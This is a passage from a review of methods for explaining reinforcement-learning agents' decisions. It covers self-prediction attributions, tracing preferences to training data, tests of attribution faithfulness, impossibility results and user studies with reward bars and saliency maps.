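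Some wrong predictions break the rules of the game, so people can find them without a simulator. Lam and colleagues had five developers and designers of a Tug of War agent search its plans for faults, which took about four hours in total. The agent plans with a learned model of the game and a separate function that values the positions the model predicts. The team found that the model predicted two Immortals for the opponent, who had no building that could produce them. It also predicted different numbers of Marines in the bottom lane depending on what the players bought in the top lane, although the lanes don't affect each other. The team also found faults in the valuing function, which treated two nearly identical positions as leading to quite different wins, one by destroying the enemy's top base and the other by destroying the bottom base.

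Lam and colleagues then wrote a script to search six games the agent had lost for one of these faults, expecting a base to regain health. In four of them, the agent made this mistake shortly before losing. They don't report running the script on games the agent won, so it is unclear whether the fault contributed much to the losses.

### Lunar Lander: reasons that look right

Lin and colleagues used their explanations both to confirm good reasoning and to find bad reasoning. In their main Lunar Lander example, the rocket was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent narrowly preferred the main engine to the right engine. The right engine would have slowed the fall and straightened the rocket, but it would also have pushed the rocket further left, where it might miss the pad. The agent's reasons, distance to the pad and contact for the right leg, fit this account. Lin and colleagues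 say such examples can increase confidence in the agent's general reasoning.

How much confidence an agent's reasons should give us depends on whether they could have looked wrong. In one state that Lin and colleagues discuss, a lander had one leg on the ground and would land safely whatever it did. It preferred firing its left engine to doing nothing, even though the landing feature counted against the left engine. They suggest that this may be arbitrary, or that doing nothing would land the craft sooner, which sometimes earns less because it could have moved closer to the centre of the pad first. If a puzzling contribution can be explained afterwards in either way, a sensible-looking one is only weak evidence in the agent's favour.

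An agent can also play well for a bad reason that its outcome features don't reveal. In Pong, the computer opponent always follows the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that agents can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. An outcome-based explanation might be that the agent moved up because it expected to return the ball. That would be true, but it wouldn't show that the prediction would fail against an opponent that moved differently. Finding this fault requires an attribution over state features or a test with a different opponent.

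### CartPole: the same state in a mirror

In one CartPole state, the cart was close to the right end of the track and moving right, with the pole almost upright. The agent pushed left, mainly because the cart was near the edge. Lin and colleagues then multiplied all four observations by −1, which put the cart close to the left end and moving left. The agent pushed left again, this time towards the edge. The minimal sufficient explanation was keeping the pole upright on the left side, and the nearby edge had too little influence to change the decision.

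CartPole works the same way in both directions, so if pushing left is better in the original state, pushing right must be better in its mirror image. The agent therefore made a mistake in at least one of the two states, unless both pushes are equally good. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require knowing the best policy.

The test does not show which choice was wrong. Lin and colleagues rely on the common-sense view that a cart should move away from the edge. That is probably right here, but pushing a cart one way tips the pole the other way, so a controller sometimes has to move briefly towards an edge to get away from it. Simulating both pushes would show which one was wrong.

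They conclude that the agent put too much weight on the pole's angle and had not learned how important the left edge is. A wrong prediction could also produce this explanation. If the agent expected to stay on the track after either push, the edge would contribute little to its preference even with a large weight. Comparing the agent's predictions with a simulation from that state would distinguish the two faults, but the paper reports prediction errors only as averages over many states.

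It is sometimes right for the pole's angle to outweigh the edge. In another state, the cart was moving left and the pole was already leaning dangerously to the left. The agent pushed left to get the cart back under the pole, although its explanation showed that pushing right would have been better for staying clear of the left edge. Lin and colleagues judged this choice sensible. The two explanations look much alike, so a reader must know how close the cart is to the edge and how far the pole is leaning to tell the good trade-off from the bad one.

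### Tug of War: two lost games

The 17-feature Tug of War agent's reasons look sound in one state, where it had too few Marines to stop Immortals attacking its top base. It bought four Marine buildings and one Baneling building for the top lane rather than ten Marine buildings and one Baneling building for the bottom. The main reason was the damage Immortals would do to the top base. The agent predicted almost none after the purchase it chose, and a loss of 80% of the base's health after the alternative.

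Two other examples come from games that the agent lost to opponents it had never met.

In the first of these games, a large enemy force was attacking the bottom lane. The agent had 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, which was enough to defend its base. It bought only one Baneling building there and lost the base. Lin and colleagues compared this purchase with buying two Marine buildings and four Baneling buildings in the same lane. The explanation showed that the larger purchase would defend the bottom base better, but the damage the agent expected to do with Banelings in the top lane outweighed this advantage. Lin and colleagues infer that the agent was saving minerals to buy more Baneling buildings for the top lane later.

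They say the agent misjudged the relative values of attack and defence. The fault looks at least partly like a wrong prediction, because the game ends as soon as either player loses a base. If the bottom base was about to fall, the agent would never do most of the damage it predicted in the top lane, so an accurate prediction would have been much lower. The prediction may have been accurate for the opponent the agent trained against, which apparently never won by such an attack. The plan to save money is only an inference, because the agent has no feature for money.

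In the other lost game, the agent's top base was down to about 35% of its health, and enemy Banelings were strong enough to kill nearly all the units defending it. The agent bought two Baneling buildings for the bottom lane. The alternative was one Immortal building for the top lane, which makes sense because Immortals beat Banelings. The agent predicted that the Immortals would reduce the damage to its top base, but it gave more credit to the damage that its own Banelings would do to the enemy's bottom base. It lost the top base two waves later. (The paper also says that the agent spent all its money defending the top lane, which contradicts the purchase it lists.)

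This choice was less clearly a mistake. Lin and colleagues call it only "arguably sub-optimal". If one Immortal building could not have saved the base, a counter-attack in the other lane may have been the agent's best chance, and the explanation would describe a reasonable gamble. Replaying the game with the other purchase would have shown whether the base could survive.

### Causes and repairs that nobody tested

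The examples show that these explanations can lead an engineer to a specific suspicion, such as "this agent ignores the left edge", but not how often they do. Lin and colleagues chose the states themselves and don't say how many they examined. In Tug of War, they also knew that the agent went on to lose, which makes it easy to see any reason for its last moves as a mistake.

Their accounts of what went wrong in training are guesses. They write that the CartPole agent "presumably" had little experience near the left edge, and that the Tug of War agent "likely" misjudged because it had never lost to an attack in the bottom lane. They could have checked the first guess by counting how often the agent visited each end of the track. They recommend more training on the left side and against more varied opponents, but did not retrain either agent to see whether this would help.

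*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of such a test on a different kind of agent. It turned trained agents into short, readable programs. In the submarine game Seaquest, the program collected divers but seldom brought them to safety, because the game rewarded it for killing enemies instead. The researchers added one line that made the submarine surface whenever it was carrying a diver, and the share of cases in which it saved at least one rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. An engineer cannot add a line to a neural network, so the equivalent test for an ESP agent would be to retrain it and examine the same states again.

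### Tracing a preference back to training

Another way to test a guess about training is to remove some of the agent's experience and see whether the preference changes. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this in *D'BEAST* with an agent that learned to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent stores its action values in a table and updates one entry after every step. The researchers logged every update, so they could replay the updates in order from the same initial table and get exactly the same agent.

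They define a bad experience as an update in which something went wrong: a collision, leaving the road, failing to yield to a pedestrian, crossing a lane edge, or getting too close to an object. They then built three versions of the agent from the log:

- FULL repeats every update.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes the penalties, so that leaving the road still ends the drive but no longer costs 100 points.

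The full task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked car and a pedestrian. The agent trained in six stages of increasing difficulty, and the researchers edited the log of one stage at a time. From 40 starting positions, the three versions completed the course this many times:

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
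| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked car | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

NEUTRALIZE did much worse than SKIP in the loop and pedestrian stages. An agent's memory of driving off the road without a penalty still includes the points it earned for moving forward, so the agent can rate that action highly.

To explain a single preference, Irfan and colleagues started with a drive in which SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed. They found the last of its final ten decisions at which FULL would have acted differently. FULL's action is the chosen action $A$, and the failing version's action is the contrast action $B$. They searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that FULL needs in order to prefer $A$.

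In one example, FULL preferred to steer left and brake, while SKIP drove straight on with the throttle open and left the road. FULL's preference, $Q(A) - Q(B)$, was 6.14. It depended on one event in training episode 435, when the agent drove straight on in the same state and left the road. Without that event, the preference was −1.49, so the agent would have driven straight on. With the event but without its penalty, the preference was 0.48. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 points that the event added to the preference. The other 1.97 points come from the rest of the event, including its ending the drive.

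For each of the 47 decisions, the search found a group of bad experiences whose removal changed FULL's choice, and in 46 cases FULL switched to the contrast action. Removing a single bad experience was enough for 25 of the decisions. Removing the same number of other bad experiences in each case, chosen at random, never changed the choice, which is unsurprising because each experience updates only one entry in a table. A harder control, removing ordinary experiences of action $B$ in the same state, changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so the bad experiences are not always the only ones that matter.

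The researchers also let SKIP or NEUTRALIZE drive up to the decision and then handed control to FULL. FULL completed the course in three of nine drives, and in none of them when it lacked the bad experiences the search had identified. In the other six, it took over too late, at most four steps before the car left the road.

These results are exact for the recorded log, but they don't account for how different training would have changed that log. An agent that had trained without the accident in episode 435 would have driven differently afterwards and had other accidents. Many of the agent's choices on the full task were close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between its two best actions, so small edits could easily reverse them. SKIP and NEUTRALIZE changed about a fifth of the final stage's updates, and Irfan and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number of ordinary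 updates. They also trained each stage only once. FULL passed through the state being explained in only 38 of 140 cases, so most of the explanations concern situations that the trained agent avoids.

Removing records from a log can show that an agent brakes because it once crashed, but it cannot test the causes that Lin and colleagues proposed, because those are experiences their agents did not have. Showing that an agent neglects the left edge because it was rarely there requires adding the missing experience and retraining the agent.

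For neural networks, every update can affect every action value, and repeating the training for each record would take far too long. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, estimate the effect of a record instead. If $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an action, and $L(\theta, z)$ is the training objective for record $z$, the influence of the record is

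$$I(z) = \sum_j \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_j, z),$$

summed over the training steps $j$ that used it. The influence is positive if training on the record moved the network's weights in a direction that also increases $f$. In a small grid game, the records that did most harm to the agent's return were often those in which it had misjudged an action, for instance by treating a poor move as better than average. The researchers confirmed this by simulating what the actions were really worth. Filtering out harmful records during training made agents learn faster and reach higher returns, so in this case they did test the repair.

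This estimate covers only one round of training, after which the agent collects new data. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a record's influence through later rounds and found Lunar Lander records that looked harmful at first but helped in the long run. They also calculated how each record changes the data that the agent collects later, an effect that the fixed log in *D'BEAST* leaves out. Including this effect made almost no difference over two rounds of training with two simulated robots. The estimates correlated only weakly with what happened when the researchers removed groups of records and retrained (about 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a single-round method). They may be good enough for filtering thousands of records, but they are a poor basis for blaming one record for a particular decision.

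An older approach traces decisions to groups of similar episodes. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce its results and found that three of the main claims held only partially.

### Explaining a pattern of behaviour

A single preference near the left edge of a CartPole track may be a fluke. To show that an agent neglects the edge in general, we need to measure how it acts across many such states. Rachum and colleagues propose a way to define such patterns, which they call behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning, or BXRL. A behaviour measure $m(\pi)$ is any function that takes a policy and returns a number, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, it could be the average probability of *not* slowing down, over a fixed set of situations in which another car is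 close ahead:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\left[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\right]$$

Because the situations are fixed, calculating the measure requires no driving, and its gradient shows how each of the network's weights affects the behaviour.

Contrasts fit the same form. The measure $\pi(a \mid o) - \pi(b \mid o)$ compares two actions in one situation, and $\pi(a \mid o_1) - \pi(a \mid o_2)$ compares the same action in two situations. One could use the second to ask why a lander fired its engine now but not a moment ago.

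Rachum and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent on a simulated four-lane highway. They picked six situations in which the agent steered or accelerated into a crash, and measured its tendency to collide as the average probability that it would repeat those actions. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million steps. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward favored speed. Driving at top speed earns up to 0.4 points per step more than driving slowly, and a collision subtracts 1 point, so three fast steps can more than offset the penalty, leaving aside any later reward that the crash cuts off. The agent did not misjudge this trade-off, but its designers set the collision penalty too low if they wanted a cautious driver.

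The researchers worked this out from the reward and the training curves because they have not built a BXRL method. They only describe how three existing methods could explain a behaviour measure. The influence scores of Hu and colleagues could show which training records strengthened the behaviour, if $m(\pi)$ replaced $f$. Shapley values could divide the measure among the features the agent observes. A third method could search for the smallest policy change that would bring the measure down to a chosen level, for example by shifting probability from "faster" to "slower" when a car is close ahead.

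Choosing the situations is the hard part. A measure of overtaking that only uses situations with a car 20 metres ahead will miss overtaking by an agent that waits until the car is 10 metres ahead. The measure may also include situations that an agent never enters, where the agent's action probabilities mean little.

An ESP agent's contributions would be easy to average across states. They add up to the preference in each state, so their averages add up to the average preference. Comparing their averages over a few hundred states near the left edge with those over the mirror images of the same states would show whether the CartPole agent consistently undervalues one side of the track.

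### Comparing what two agents want

Two agents can also disagree about a trade-off without either being wrong, as when one driver values speed more than another does. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) try to separate such differences in preference from differences in how well the agents perform the task.

Their method lets one agent drive until the other would choose a different action. From that state, it lets each agent continue separately for ten steps and records where they end up. It counts the disagreement as a matter of preference if three conditions hold:

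- Both agents are confident. The method converts each agent's action values into shares with a softmax, and the top shares of the two agents must average more than 0.8.
- The agents value the state where they disagreed about equally, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Each agent values the state it ends up in about as highly as the other agent values its own.

If one agent is much less satisfied with where it ended up, the method puts the disagreement down to ability.

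The researchers tested this on a merging task, in which a car has to move into a lane that another car occupies. They compared a cautious agent, which slowed down and merged behind the other car, with four agents whose reward gave increasing weight to progress along the road. As controls, they compared each of the four with an agent trained in the same way, and with one that had only a tenth of the training and had not learned the task.

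| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious agent | Matters of preference | Matters of preference in either control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 0 |

These counts match how the agents drove. The agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, like the cautious agent, while the other three sped up and merged in front. Some filter is necessary because even agents with the same reward and the same amount of training disagreed about 2,000 times or more in most of the control comparisons.

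The method then compares the states in which the two agents ended up and lists the features that differ significantly. In one case, it listed the cautious agent as preferring smaller values of its position coordinates, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. This describes the state the agent tends to be in after ten steps, but doesn't show which of those differences affected its choice of actions. Some may be side effects of driving slowly.

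The confidence condition is weaker than it sounds. With five actions, a softmax gives the best one a share above 0.8 if it leads each of the others by just 3 points, and a successful merge in this task earns 1,000. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the thresholds, which the user must choose.

A more serious problem is that the method measures ability by how highly each agent values its own results. The badly trained agent in the control was easy to detect, but a skilled agent that misjudges one kind of situation might not be. If it underestimates the risk of a crash when merging in front of the other car, it will value that position as highly as the cautious agent values the space behind, and the method will attribute its choice to a preference for speed. Simulating both manoeuvres and counting the crashes would reveal the error.

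## Tests of accuracy and of usefulness to people

An explanation of a skilled agent can be misleading, so researchers have to test the explanation separately from the agent. They test whether an attribution matches what the agent computed, whether it predicts what the agent would do if something changed, and whether it helps a person with a task such as finding a fault. A method can do well on one test and badly on another. The chess puzzles used to evaluate SARFA, for instance, tested whether its maps helped players, but not whether the maps described the engine's calculation.

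### Removal tests

Researchers most often check accuracy by removing features. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the features that an explanation ranks highest should badly hurt the agent's performance, and removing those it ranks lowest should make little difference.

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared seven attribution methods on four games whose observations are lists of numbers. In a masking test, they set features to zero and measured how often the agent still chose the same action. In a noise test, they added a little random noise to the features and measured how far the agent's output moved. They repeated both tests for every possible number of features and combined the results into one score.

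The table shows most of their results for Lunar Lander. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues invented, trains decision trees to copy the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for the agent's own network. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for states close to the current one.

| Method | Same action, top features masked (lower is better) | Same action, bottom features masked (higher is better) | Change from noise in top features (higher is better) | Change from noise in bottom features (lower is better) |
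|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| Blur method | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 |

TabularSHAP came first of the seven methods on both masking scores and fifth on both noise scores. TabularLIME came fifth on both masking scores and first on both noise scores. For SARFA and the blur method, adding noise to the features they ranked lowest changed the output more than adding noise to the features they ranked highest. With a random ranking, the two changes would be about equal, so these methods ranked features worse than random on this test.

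The masking test has a weakness in Lunar Lander, where zero is an ordinary reading. Setting a falling lander's vertical speed to zero gives the agent the reading of a lander that isn't falling, instead of hiding the speed. Setting only the height to zero produces a lander that is level with the pad but still falling fast, which a well-trained agent would seldom have seen.

The scoring also favoured methods that produce negative attributions. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features from each of these methods once by absolute value and once by signed value, and kept the better result. SARFA and the blur method produce only positive scores, so each had only one ranking.

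A removal test can also favor methods that work the way the test does. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which studied models that make predictions from databases, scored explanations using the same kind of removal that most of its methods used to compute them. Those methods got similar scores, while a method that used a different kind of removal usually got quite different ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that TabularLIME got good noise scores for a similar reason, because the method and the test both perturb the input and measure the output for the same action.

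One remedy is to use only altered states that the agent could reach. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) generated altered states for an agent that moves bikes between the stations of a simulated bike-sharing scheme. Of the states generated by a neural network, 82% were plausible, meaning they broke none of three rules, one of which was that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. All the states found by a search that tried out sequences of actions in the simulator were plausible. The search took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, while the neural network took less than a millisecond after many hours of training. Reachable states are also less useful for testing one feature at a time, since moving a bike changes the count at two stations.

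For an agent with embedded self-predictions, the contrast action's predictions are natural replacement values, but the result still depends on which action the test starts from. In the war game with the combining function $C = e(1-d)$, integrated gradients gave +0.35 to enemy damage and −0.26 to own damage. If we start from the chosen action and replace one prediction at a time with the contrast action's, replacing enemy damage changes the value by 0.25 and replacing own damage changes it by 0.36. Own damage then ranks first, and the attribution is marked as wrong. If we start from the contrast action and insert the chosen action's predictions one at a time, the changes are 0.45 and 0.16, so enemy damage ranks first, as it does in the attribution.

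### Tests with a known answer

Another check is to test the method on a model whose workings are known. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls this a white box check and suggests using a transparent model such as a decision tree. If the tree never uses a feature, a method that gives that feature credit is apparently wrong.

Even a white box check can be debatable. In the road-sign example, it would reject the conditional average for crediting a distance that Agent A never uses, although that credit correctly measures how informative the distance is. For features that the model does use, knowing the formula often isn't enough to determine the correct attribution. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the value of $x^2y$ differently between $x$ and $y$, though both are calculated correctly.

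An attribution method that builds impossible states may also pass a test on a transparent model but fail on a neural network. For example, a hand-written rule that fires the engine whenever the lander is falling faster than a certain speed gives a sensible output even for an impossible state, but a neural network's output could be almost anything.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial tables of data and found that no method was best under all conditions. It recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy rather than its reputation.

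### Predicting what the agent would do

An engineer who reads that speed contributed +11 to a preference may want to know what would happen if the lander were falling slightly faster. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations on such questions. Its benchmark has three agents that play Crafter, an open-world game, with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one loses points for attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of an agent and predicts the agent's decision in a new state. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions. The model might correctly guess that the diamond seeker will go for a diamond even without the explanation, so the scores are most informative when compared with a baseline in which the model gets no explanation.

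Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attributions can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers methods with two properties. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

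where $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be a single point or a whole set of data. A linear method, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model. Integrated gradients and the Shapley values computed by the SHAP package have both properties.

Suppose the war-game agent predicts 10 surviving soldiers after the chosen action and none after the contrast action, and its action value depends only on this number. Under one combining function, the value rises steadily from 0.2 with no soldiers to 0.7 with 10. Under a second, it rises from 0.2 to 0.9 with 6 soldiers, then falls to 0.7 with 10, perhaps because a large army uses up money. Completeness requires an attribution of +0.5 in both cases. An eleventh soldier would raise the value under the first function and lower it under the second, but a reader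 couldn't tell from the attribution which would happen.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. They fix how the model behaves near the input, then change its behaviour elsewhere to give the attribution any value they choose. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and have identical attributions.

To state the result precisely, they imagine a user who tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising one kind, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

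$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. A user who knows that the model is simpler than this may learn more from an attribution. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may still work well for the networks that training usually produces.

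Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The networks were not reinforcement-learning agents, but the same questions would apply to an agent's action values.

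The theorem can also apply to contrastive explanations, which compare two actions by their outcome features. Lin and colleagues define soundness as completeness with the contrast action's predictions as the baseline, and their combining function is a neural network. The theorem's assumption about the baseline holds whenever the predictions for the two actions differ by more than the change the user has in mind.

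Attributions for a weighted sum can be used to predict the effect of further changes to its inputs. If each extra frame of engine fire always subtracts 0.3 points, dividing the fuel contribution by the difference in frames gives that rate, which applies to any further change. Reward decomposition has the same advantage, because the action value is a plain sum of its components. But this works only for changes to the predicted outcomes. The component values don't show whether the lander would still fire its engine if it were falling faster, since that depends on how the network turns its observations into predictions.

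The theorem also does not address how to divide a preference the agent already has, which is the question contrastive attribution was designed to answer. The +0.5 for soldiers is correct under both combining functions, but it is not a forecast.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too steeply. For the soldiers, running the combining function once with 11 in place of 10 would be enough. If the question is about the state, the change should be possible in the game, as it was when Atrey and colleagues moved bricks and enemies.

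Retraining an agent can also change its explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are closely correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features. One lander might depend mainly on predicted leg contact and another on predicted safe landing, so faithful rankings of their features must differ. An engineer who sees a new explanation after retraining an agent therefore can't assume that the agent's behaviour has changed.

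### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early controlled experiment on whether explanations help people. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack something in one of four areas of the map each turn. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's expected reward of each type for each action, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

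At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas, for example that the agent tries to maximise its score.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group did. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had not. The advantage from saliency maps was less certain, because a difference at least that large would occur about 9% of the time if the maps had no effect.

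The predictions were less encouraging, as no group became more accurate over the 14 decisions. On three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly predicted an attack because the target had the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. Every participant who saw only reward bars predicted another decision wrongly, apparently because it depended on the agent's own health, which the bars didn't show.

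The explanations also take effort to use. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the same experiment, Anderson and colleagues report that the reward bars were significantly more mentally demanding than saliency maps alone. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

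The agent also had a real fault. It expected large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies, because it had learned its values with Sarsa, and those values reflected the random attacks it made during training. Only eight participants noticed the fault. All eight had seen reward bars, but the large majority of people who saw the bars missed it. If half the participants saw the bars, the chance that all eight would be among them by luck is 1 in 256. However, the researchers picked out this pattern from 18 themes in the descriptions, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

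### Reward bars with summaries of behaviour

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether reward bars work better when people see them for well-chosen moments. A program called HIGHLIGHTS selects states where the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward. Participants saw either these states or states picked at random from the agent's play, with or without reward bars. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people about agents driving on a highway and 159 about agents playing Pac-Man.

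Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether a driving agent gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. Reward bars improved their answers in both tasks. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and overall it did not significantly improve answers when people already had the bars, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with both aids were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% with bars and random states and 18% with random states alone.

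The task suited the bars very well, since a tall bar for speed almost gives the answer. The groups also differed in that people with bars saw still images and the others saw videos.

Septon and colleagues describe the bars as reflecting the agent's true decision-making, but they trained each component to assume that the next action would be the best one for that component. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found that values learned this way can include rewards the agent will never collect. The bars showed the numbers the agent added up to choose an action, but not necessarily what would happen after it acted. People could still use the bars to identify the priorities the designers had set, so an explanation can be useful for that purpose even if it is inaccurate for another.

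### Contrastive and complete explanations

Contrastive explanations may not always serve people best, even when people ask contrastive questions. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared contrastive explanations with complete explanations of agents' policies. People often preferred the complete ones, which were never worse as long as they were reasonably short. The contrastive ones were also harder to work with.

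A reader of a contrastive explanation has to keep the rejected action in mind and work out what the explanation left out. When a lander's reward has five components, readers may find it easier to follow all the values for both actions than only the differences. The result doesn't show how to present 131 contributions, which would make a long list.

### Finding faults or gaining trust

In an earlier survey of explainable reinforcement learning, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn that plausible but invalid explanations can increase trust without justifying it. Many studies, including that of VisionMask, can't detect this because their participants judge only whether an explanation seems helpful or reasonable.

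Studies that measure both people's performance and their opinions often find that the two don't match. In Septon and colleagues' experiments, reward bars improved people's answers but didn't make them more confident or satisfied than video summaries did. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study in which 20 people saw summaries of how several agents worked together. The new summaries helped participants answer questions about coordination, but participants' ratings showed only a limited preference for them.

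Faulty agents seem harder to understand than sound ones. *xSRL* (2024) gave 270 people explanations of agents that had to navigate without breaking safety constraints. With explanations of single decisions, people answered 68.9% of questions correctly for safe agents but only 48.1% for unsafe ones. Combining these explanations with a summary of the agent's behaviour raised the figures to 77.4% and 60.4%. For unsafe agents, the summary alone did as well as the combination. Every group saw some explanation, so the results don't show how people would have done without one.

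A case from industry gives more direct evidence of usefulness. Xiong and colleagues describe a bot in the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that attacked twice before using a special skill, where an expert would attack once. A Shapley attribution for the extra attack showed that the main reason was an input marking the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug in which the program failed to register, after an attack, that the bot was still on the ground. After they fixed it, the bot learned the expert sequence. This is a single success, reported by the method's inventors.

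*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a more demanding measure than people's answers. Participants see a feature-based explanation, a replay of the robot's behaviour, or nothing, and then demonstrate better behaviour to a robot arm whose reward is wrong. The researchers measure how good a reward function the robot can learn from those demonstrations. A similar study could test whether explaining a misjudged trade-off helps people correct it.

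Some tests ask people to predict the choices of a model that imitates the agent, rather than those of the agent itself. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning looked at scenes from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree that imitated the agent, then predicted what the tree would do. A correct answer shows that they could read the tree, but the agent may choose differently.

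Neither Lin and colleagues' paper on embedded self-predictions nor Beechey and colleagues' paper on Shapley explanations includes a user study. The results for reward bars may not apply to these methods, because a reward bar shows points that the agent expects to gain or lose, while a contribution from integrated gradients is harder to explain to a non-expert.

The agents in these tests were small by current standards. Xiong and colleagues' Lunar Lander network had layers of 64 units and about 5,000 adjustable weights. Their largest observations were screen images from Breakout and Pong. Their longest list of readings, from a basketball game with 52 actions, had 520 numbers. Septon and colleagues' highway agents had two hidden layers of 256 units, and their Pac-Man agents used the standard Atari design.

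None of these experiments explained an agent built from a language model. They used language models only alongside conventional agents, to predict the agent's decisions in the Crafter benchmark and to present explanations in TalkToAgent. An agent that writes its actions as text usually has no short list of alternatives with a value for each, so someone would first have to decide which alternatives to compare and how to measure the agent's preference between them.
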